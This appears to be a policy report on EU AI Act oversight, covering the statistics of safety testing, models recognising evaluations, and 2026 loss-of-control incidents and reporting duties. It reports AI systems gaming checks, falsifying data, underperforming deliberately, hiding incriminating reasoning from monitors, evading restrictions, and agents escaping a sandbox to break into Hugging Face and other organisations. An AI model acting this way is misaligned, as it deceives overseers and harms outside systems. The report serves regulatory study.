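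Zero Energy also shows a tension in Article 55, which requires methods that are both standardised and state of the art. The institute expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer, but two models solved it the first time they were tested on it. A standard for hacking tests would therefore have to fix the method, including the access, budgets and number of runs, and let evaluators replace the network whenever a model solves it.

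### What the EU has tested

The EU has much less to show. On 10 September 2026, news came out that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Anthropic offers the model only to a limited number of approved users and that Brussels had been negotiating for access. Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), and by the time ENISA received it, version 5.1 already existed, which ENISA could not access. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) adds that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

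None of these reports gives a result. It isn't clear how much ENISA was measuring the models' danger and how much it was learning to use them to find flaws in European software. The second is sensible work for a cybersecurity agency, but it is a different exercise. The Commission has the legal power to test models itself or have others do so, yet this access came through negotiation.

The UK institute works with developers voluntarily, and it had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. That suggests the EU's difficulty lies less in its legal powers than in having a team that developers want to work with and that can build something like Zero Energy. Three months is a long delay in this field. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never got into Zero Energy, but by November a model from the same company was getting in every time.

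### What a clean result proves

Zero Energy gave a positive result, but a provider that wants to show its model is safe needs a negative one. If n tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Because of the same limit, testing alone can't establish aviation's failure rate.

Suppose a model with its safeguards on has some unknown probability *p* of giving dangerous help each time someone uses it. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a result only one time in twenty:

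(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate left open | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true failure rate may be far lower, even zero. But a provider with 300 clean trials can't tell a model that never fails from one that would fail 10,000 times in a million uses, and popular models handle many millions of requests. Current safeguards do not yet produce clean results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra declines 91.5 per cent of cyber-related jailbreak attempts (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals).

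A short test can easily miss dangerous behaviour. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models in 2026, and in 10 of those runs (about 8 per cent) an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. At that rate, a tester who ran the challenge ten times would have had a 43 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The rate is an average across models that may have differed a good deal, so a tester who happened to pick the best-behaved one might have seen nothing wrong in a hundred runs.

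### Why the assumptions rarely hold

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but testers often ask a model the same question many times and get similar answers, which makes the bound too low. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 questions asked ten times each. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of times each question is asked and ρ measures how alike the answers to the same question are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to 5.5 per cent.

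The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and even small differences in wording can make that assumption false. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes of syntax made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. A model that fails once in ten thousand ordinary trials might fail nearly every time for an attacker who has such a prompt.

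The conditions also have to stay fixed. A provider that updates the model, changes the filter in front of it or connects it to new tools is, strictly speaking, selling an untested product.

A statistical certificate would have to specify all of this in advance, as Levy and Perl propose. Their tool is also designed to overcome the 3/n limit. For each altered input, it records the system's confidence in its strongest wrong answer. It checks whether those scores follow a bell curve, transforms them if they don't, and uses the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did in the test. On networks of about 300 artificial neurons, small enough to calculate the exact answer, the estimates were less than one percentage point off.

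But an error of that size is too large for checking a rate of one in a million. The tool's extra precision also depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and the rare failures that matter most are at the far end, where there is the least data to check the assumption. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption doesn't hold everywhere, for example in language models faced with random typing errors. The tool also needs a definite right answer to compare with the wrong ones. A braking system either detects a pedestrian or doesn't, but a request for help with network code may be harmless or dangerous depending on who makes it.

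A certificate might still work for a narrow component, such as a filter that blocks questions about a fixed list of pathogens. The authority could draw test questions from real traffic and set a maximum miss rate. The certificate would cover accidental and casual misuse, but would not cover attacks by someone who studies the filter. It would be valid only until the company changed the filter.

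## Whether the required tests can find deceptive behaviour

When there are no failures in n trials, the 3/n upper bound on the failure rate holds only if the model behaves in use as it did in the trials. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests for years because they ran differently in the laboratory than on the road.

### The Volkswagen case

The engine software in these cars used signals such as speed, running time and steering wheel position to detect whether the car was on a test stand, where the wheels turn but nobody steers. It switched the emissions controls fully on during a test and turned them down in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA counted about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years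 2009 to 2016. Volkswagen put the worldwide number at about 11 million.

Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed Volkswagen's software, which would have recognised the test each time. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to a few diesel cars and measured their emissions on the road. Their results led regulators to question Volkswagen, which admitted the cheating in September 2015. Within days the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software.

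Cars fall outside the New Legislative Framework and go through type approval, a related but stricter procedure in which a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale. The rigged cars sold in Europe had that approval. The EU responded by adding road tests to the procedure and passing Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. National authorities must now check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before. The Commission can test vehicles itself, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to 30,000 euros per vehicle.

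The analogy with AI models is imperfect. Some people at Volkswagen and PIP knew what the inspectors were missing, whereas a model may learn to deceive during training without anyone at the developer noticing. An instrument can also measure nitrogen oxides in any minute of driving, but a model might mislead someone in one task out of thousands, and a person would still have to judge whether it was deception or a mistake.

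### How often models recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use, drawn from conversations and coding sessions. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest. The exact figures are slightly uncertain because the writing style of the model that produced each record also affected the ratings.

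These scores show what models can do when asked. They also depend on the models answering honestly, which a deceptive model would have reason not to do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the models' answers are honest.

Testers can instead read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and count how often it mentions being tested. Apollo Research did this with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intended).

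Even a low rate of such remarks would not have shown that the model was unaware of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's figures for two successive Anthropic models. When asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. Yet the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model also recognised tests at significant rates and did not always say so.

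### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and the evidence on this is more mixed. Anthropic repeated its behavioural tests on Opus 4.6 while suppressing the internal activity that the model shows when it recognises a test. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, while other results hardly changed. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi quotes Anthropic's two explanations and says it should not be hard to find out which is right. One is that the model may be more open to misuse in real life than the ordinary tests suggest. The other is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the same suspicion would protect real users too.

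Other experiments have found effects of different sizes. In the research that Donnelly and colleagues review, strengthening or weakening a model's sense of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Another team added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open models, or removed such remarks, and found at most small effects on the answers.

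Recognising a test can make a model look better or worse than it is, whereas Volkswagen's software only made cars look cleaner. A model may behave worse in a test if it believes that nothing it does there has consequences. The AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not yet tell how far this influenced its behaviour.

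Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios, including one that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, but withheld the results because the model showed clear signs of recognising all three as tests. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company explains that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind. The explanation was candid, but withholding the results left outsiders with no measurement of how the model would behave in those situations.

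### Behaviour that appears only in groups

Even a model that does not recognise tests can behave differently in use, because it may then work alongside other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one automatic check wrongly rejected correct code. An agent could pass that check only by cheating, which its instructions forbade.

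Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat in the record, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one.

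A tester who examined Luna alone would have reported a cheating rate of 7 per cent, which was accurate but a poor guide to its behaviour in a team. The effect isn't universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Some agents also cheated without a team. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible checks would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, so a tester might have found the weakness with less effort by varying the instructions. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty check, so the results may not apply to other work.

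### What a pass is worth

Suppose that one model in ten is deceptive, meaning that it would mislead its developers or users in real use. This figure is invented, because nobody knows the real one. Suppose also that honest models pass a test for deception 95 per cent of the time and fail by accident otherwise. If *q* is the share of deceptive models that pass, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model which passed is deceptive:

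P(deceptive | pass) = 0.10q / (0.10q + 0.90 × 0.95)

If q is 50 per cent, 905 of a thousand models would pass, 855 of them honest and 50 deceptive. The probability that a model that passes is deceptive is therefore 50/905, or about 5.5 per cent.

| Deceptive models that pass (q) | Probability of deception after a pass | Probability of deception after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
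| 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 10.5% | 0% |

If deceptive models pass as often as honest ones, a pass leaves the probability of deception at 10 per cent. If deceptive models always pass and honest ones sometimes fail, a pass makes deception slightly more likely.

Running more tests helps if the results are independent. With q at 50 per cent, ten passes in a row would lower the probability to about 0.02 per cent. But suppose half of the deceptive models recognise every test and behave just like honest models. More tests would then detect only the other half, leaving 50 deceptive models for every 900 honest ones, and the probability would never fall below 5.3 per cent.

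The recognition rates for Astra and Opus 4.6 make a high q more plausible for any deceptive model. They are not estimates of q, because a model that recognises a test may not be deceptive.

### What the Code requires

In the Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues define deception to include a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". They list the ability to recognise a test as a possible source of systemic risk, along with tendencies such as deceiving people, seeking power and colluding with other AI models.

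Several of the Code's rules on testing bear on deception:

- Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers.
- They must test it with the kinds of tools and software that they expect people to use with it. For a model sold to work in teams of agents, this should mean testing it in teams.
- They must make sure that results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, for example by documenting how the test environment differs from real use.
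- They must update the Model Report if later developments seriously undermine that validity.

A provider that took these rules seriously would tell the AI Office how often its model recognised that it was being tested and how far the results could still be trusted. But the Code doesn't specifically require providers to report a recognition rate, or set a rate above which a result no longer counts. Li and colleagues recommend measuring recognition alongside every safety test. The AI Office could treat this practice as part of the state of the art without changing the Code.

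The rules on risk tiers are weaker. A company must define its tiers by a model's capabilities, but including propensities is optional. It could therefore write tiers for loss of control without limiting how often a model misleads people. A good argument for relying on capabilities is that a deceptive model can fake good behaviour more easily than an ability it lacks, so the cautious approach is to assume that a model able to deceive might do so.

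However, a company whose model reaches a high tier still has to justify releasing it, and the justification may rest on the model's good behaviour. OpenAI describes Astra's underlying alignment as the main safeguard against harm from the model's own misbehaviour. Apollo's tests were meant to provide evidence about that alignment, but Apollo did not think they provided much.

### Looking for an equivalent of the road test

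The road test worked because it measured ordinary driving, which the software did not identify as a test. One possible equivalent for AI is interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. An examiner who could see from this activity that a model had detected a test would know to discount the result.

An early study, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), found that a simple statistical classifier reading a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. But such a classifier may be responding to the wording of the prompts, and a model can process test-like wording without concluding that it is in a test.

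Donnelly and colleagues tested whether interpretability methods can detect when a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then applied three families of interpretability methods to the model's internal activity, using the sign to check the results. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear.

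They consider this an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous cues. The experiment also shows more about recognising exam questions than about recognising safety tests. The model printed the sign on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, the collection of exam questions, but on 5 per cent or fewer of the requests in several harmful-request sets.

Measuring behaviour in real use is closer to what the researchers did with the cars. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. It replayed each conversation up to the last step and had Astra complete it, with another model simulating the software tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval or disabling monitoring, in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

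The simulation was realistic but not perfect. When a judge model compared Astra's version with the original, it picked Astra's as the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. In the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

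A harder problem is that the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When tests instructed Astra to underperform without being detected, it succeeded. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

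After release, developers can observe real use instead of simulating it. OpenAI now runs automated monitoring on all public use of Astra that involves tools, and the Code requires signatories to monitor their models in use. The Code's suggested methods include studying model reasoning that outsiders can't see. Monitoring can find behaviour that no tester thought of, but only after that behaviour has affected someone.

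It also leaves the company in control of the testing. The West Virginia researchers exposed Volkswagen by testing a few cars, which they could drive without its permission, whereas OpenAI's customers would rightly object if outsiders read their conversations. An independent evaluator could open an ordinary account and give the model realistic tasks. But if serious misbehaviour were as rare as in OpenAI's simulation, the evaluator would need about 4,800 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

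Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", a change it discussed in its August 2026 risk report. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Whistleblowers are better placed to expose a deceptive company than a deceptive model. Staff might know that managers had left high recognition rates out of a Model Report, or had trained a model on scenarios resembling its tests. The AI Office has a channel for such reports, and the Code discourages retaliation against people who make them. But staff could not report that a model had learned to deceive if nobody had noticed. Even at Volkswagen, where engineers knew about the software, the cars were on sale for years before road measurements prompted the investigation.

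### What imperfect tests still catch

Defenders of testing can reply that not every deceptive model is good at deception. Under the assumptions in the worked example, a test that half of deceptive models pass still catches the other half, and a fail raises the probability of deception from 10 to 53 per cent. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the model submitted falsified measurements to auditors and deliberately underperformed to avoid losing capabilities. Tests in 2026 also caught a good deal of bad behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, some of it deceptive and some of it plain rule-breaking:

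| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified data labels in a research task (Apollo) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get past a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |

These failures are useful evidence even if Sol recognised some of the tests, because it misbehaved anyway. They also give developers something to correct.

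Astra's low rates are harder to interpret, because they could mean that it is more honest than Sol or that it is better at recognising tests. OpenAI reduced one source of doubt by building the tests with warnings and the safety reviewer after Astra's training finished, so it could not have been trained on them. OpenAI also cautions that the absence of attacks in the hacking test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

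The AI Office can treat a failed test as grounds for delaying a release until the provider has explained the failure. It should give a passed test little weight unless the provider also reports how often the model recognised that it was being tested and shows that the model behaves similarly in real or closely simulated use.

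## Loss-of-control incidents and the duty to report them

When a model does something its developer never intended, the AI Office usually depends on the developer to report it. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) acted several times on outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Outsiders revealed three of the four best-known cases, and the AI Office received a formal report on at least one of the four.

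### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, explains that the report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

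The definition is in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
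- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The words "or indirectly" broaden the definition. For example, if a nurse follows a model's wrong advice about a dose and the patient dies, the model has indirectly led to the death. The definition still covers only results that have already happened.

The same definition of a serious incident applies in Article 73, which separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such incidents to national authorities. The Commission published draft guidance on this duty in September 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The definition suits a medical scanner, whose failures tend to injure people, better than an AI agent that breaks into a company's network, which may injure nobody.

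Break-ins are not on the Act's list at all. The Code of Practice adds them for the companies that have signed it, and sets a deadline for each type of harm:

| First report due within | Type of harm |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters |
| 10 days | Death of a person |
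| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights |

The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must report a breach sooner than a death, presumably because an intruder can keep spreading while the company investigates.

The Commission's guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that this guidance isn't binding. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in that does no further damage.

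In November 2025 the Commission published a template for the reports. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company notes anything it doesn't yet know. It then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then it must have analysed the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. It keeps the records for at least five years.

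According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The template covers near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) only in its last item, where a company describes any patterns in its monitoring data that seem connected to the serious incident it is already reporting.

### The incidents of 2026

The duty to report applied throughout 2026, although the Commission could not fine a provider for breaking it until August.

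In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers revealed this on 11 September and said the agents had, among other things, tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. It is unclear when the company first knew. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's 18 September article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

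Also in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German-language site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Over two months they wrote at least 17,000 posts, many of them to one another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a team led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published its findings on 4 September, and that OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything.

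News reports conflict on whether OpenAI filed a report about the wiki incident. On 7 September The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving one but would not say when it had arrived, and KIberblick gives the same account, also from Reuters. But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. It cites its own earlier article about a Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The Next Web quotes Regnier making that remark about the wiki report, so the two versions may rest on different readings of the same statement. The published accounts do not show which is right. If OpenAI did file a report, the date matters because a company that had known about the incident for several weeks could have missed even the Code's 15-day deadline.

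The most serious case was the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the researchers had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. In its account, the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports that, once inside, they took control of a server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread to several internal systems over a weekend.

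Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had also told the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack, and said it had learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure.

OpenAI reported this incident to the AI Office (Euractiv; Fischer and Presta), but the date of the formal report is unclear. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public. If "public" refers to OpenAI's own announcement, the company contacted the Commission between 16 and 21 July, within the Code's five-day limit. But if OpenAI is right about when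 it learned of the attack, its agents had spent a weekend in another company's systems before OpenAI noticed.

The Anthropic incident became public in the same month. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Press coverage doesn't make clear who noticed first or when Anthropic knew. The Commission official said Anthropic told Brussels before the public, but this doesn't establish whether it also filed a formal report. Fischer and Presta note that Anthropic later published its own comprehensive report.

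Companies disclosed other incidents more slowly. When OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

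A reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident does little good if the developer doesn't notice the incident. In the Hugging Face case, the developer learned of the attack from the victim's disclosure, and outside researchers, rather than monitoring, found the agents on the wiki.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face intrusion?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Two facts about the case support this conclusion, and a later incident could easily lack either one.

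A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Sol was available in Europe, as European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* stresses, so OpenAI already had a provider's duties for it. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have relied on the EU AI Act's exemption for testing before release, though MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers are still debating the exemption's scope. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the German think tank cep, invokes the exemption even for the case as it happened, arguing that the affected model was unreleased and the evaluation internal. That argument gives too little weight to Sol's part in the attack.

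The agents also did real damage, taking over a server and collecting credentials. A lawyer could call this serious harm to property, and under the Code it is plainly a cybersecurity breach. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's definition covers it, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the damage to property was arguably not serious. The word "serious" allows both readings. The disagreement is worrying because this is OpenAI's worst known incident, so it should have been the easiest to classify.

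The wiki and RubyGems cases offer weaker evidence of harm. Nobody has shown measurable damage from the posts on an abandoned website. On RubyGems, even the researchers' account describes only an attempt to exploit a flaw, and a failed attempt may lead to none of the listed results. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report relatively narrowly, and the Act's wording gives that reading some support.

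### Why waiting for harm loses information

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They divide the life of an incident into stages. Applied to an escaping agent, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Example | Does Article 3(49) cover it? |
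|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A test environment has a flaw that nobody has noticed | No |
| Situation | A developer puts a capable agent in that environment | No |
| Near miss | The agent gets out and attacks a hospital's network, but the hospital's defences stop it | No |
| Harm event | The agent gets in and shuts down the hospital's systems | Probably |

The developer makes the same mistake in both of the last two rows, but whether the AI Office hears about it depends only on how good the hospital's defences are. Loss of control happens when the agent leaves the test environment, but the definition covers only the consequences.

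Near misses also tend to outnumber disasters, so a regulator that hears about them learns sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that one escape in a hundred leads to serious harm. The chance that 50 escapes lead to none is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent. After those 50 escapes, a regulator that received only reports of serious harm would more likely than not have no cases to study, while one that also received reports of near misses would have 50.

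American state laws have the same weakness. California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" in four ways, three of which require actual harm. One of those three involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face intrusion meets that test, and California officials said it did not reach the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara.

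Arnold and Llerena object to making the duty to report depend on whether the model deceived anyone or raised the risk of catastrophe. Often nobody can answer those questions until after an investigation, and the purpose of a report is to start one. The EU's definition has fewer conditions. The Code's template covers far more detail than the date and brief summary that the American laws require, but it only helps with incidents that fall within the duty to report.

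### Two older reporting duties

EU law already has broader definitions. Under a system known as vigilance, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report any serious incident with a device they sell. The definition covers any incident that "led, might have led or might lead to" death or a serious decline in someone's health. If an infusion pump delivers ten times the right dose and a nurse notices in time, the manufacturer must still report it.

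The AI Act's definition resembles this one closely but leaves out the words about what might have happened. The GDPR also requires reports before anyone has suffered:

| Law | What triggers a report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, with the Code | One of the listed harms has happened, or, under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Medical Device Regulation | Serious harm to health has happened, might have happened or might yet happen | 2, 10 or 15 days |
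| GDPR | Someone has lost, altered or gained access to personal data without authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours, where feasible |

Under the GDPR, an incident can be a breach even if there was no human attacker. HSF Kramer concludes that a company must report a breach caused by an AI agent in the same way as any other. But the GDPR protects only personal data, and Fischer and Presta note that most known attacks by agents did not expose any. In companies subject to both the GDPR and the AI Act, compliance teams often treat "without undue delay" as 72 hours in practice, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide*.

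Broad definitions have not produced complete reporting. In 1986 the US Congress's audit office found that less than 1 per cent of medical device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration. Manufacturers had to report problems but hospitals did not, until Congress required hospitals in 1990 to report device-related deaths and serious injuries. The same problem applies to AI, because the people who see a failure are often not the ones who must report it.

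Reports can also fail to reveal a problem. According to TÜV, the official rupture rate of PIP's breast implants looked ordinary for years. The reports led the French agency to the fraud only after a great many women had received the implants.

Nobody has a reliable count of the data breaches that companies fail to report. Dutch organisations have for years reported many times more breaches per head of population than Italian or Greek ones. Dutch companies are unlikely to be that much more careless with data, which suggests that many breaches go unreported.

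Data protection authorities have fined some companies for late reports. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com 475,000 euros for reporting a theft of customers' data 22 days late. The Irish authority fined Twitter 450,000 euros in 2020, partly for missing the 72-hour limit. Twitter's Irish company argued that it had reported promptly once it knew, but the authority held that it should have known days earlier, because its American parent already knew. The AI Office could use similar reasoning against a developer whose engineers knew about an escaped agent long before its lawyers did.

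But fines can also discourage reporting. Wei and Heim explain that a reporting system can aim to learn from failures or to hold companies to account, and that few systems achieve both, because people who expect punishment are less willing to report. The AI Office receives the reports and also conducts the investigations that can lead to a fine. When OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion, the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and demanded more information. The demand was justified, but it may lead a developer not to report an incident that nobody else knows about.

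The highest reporting rate that Wei and Heim cite comes from aviation, where one researcher estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the US authorities. At least ten other reporting systems supplement the main one. Air traffic staff filed 7 per cent of all reports and added details to another 7 per cent filed by others. Airlines have little reason to hide wildlife collisions, which must explain part of the high rate. But the example also shows the value of accepting reports from anyone who might witness an incident. In the AI cases of 2026, that would have meant accepting reports from the operators of the systems that the agents reached and from the researchers who traced the agents' activity.

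### Making near misses reportable

Kara's brief recommends that legislators extend the duty to report to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and require independent investigation of the most serious cases. The EU does not currently require such investigations, or require developers to share what they learn with competitors. Under the brief's recommendations, developers would also have to preserve specified data and make it easier to establish whose agent did what. Hugging Face went five days without knowing who had attacked it, which easier identification might have prevented. To encourage early and candid reports, the brief proposes trials of safe harbours, rules that protect a company from some penalties if it reports an incident.

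Arnold and Llerena would decide what to report based on how much the authorities would learn from it. An unexpected behaviour, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failed safeguard would then qualify even if nobody was harmed.

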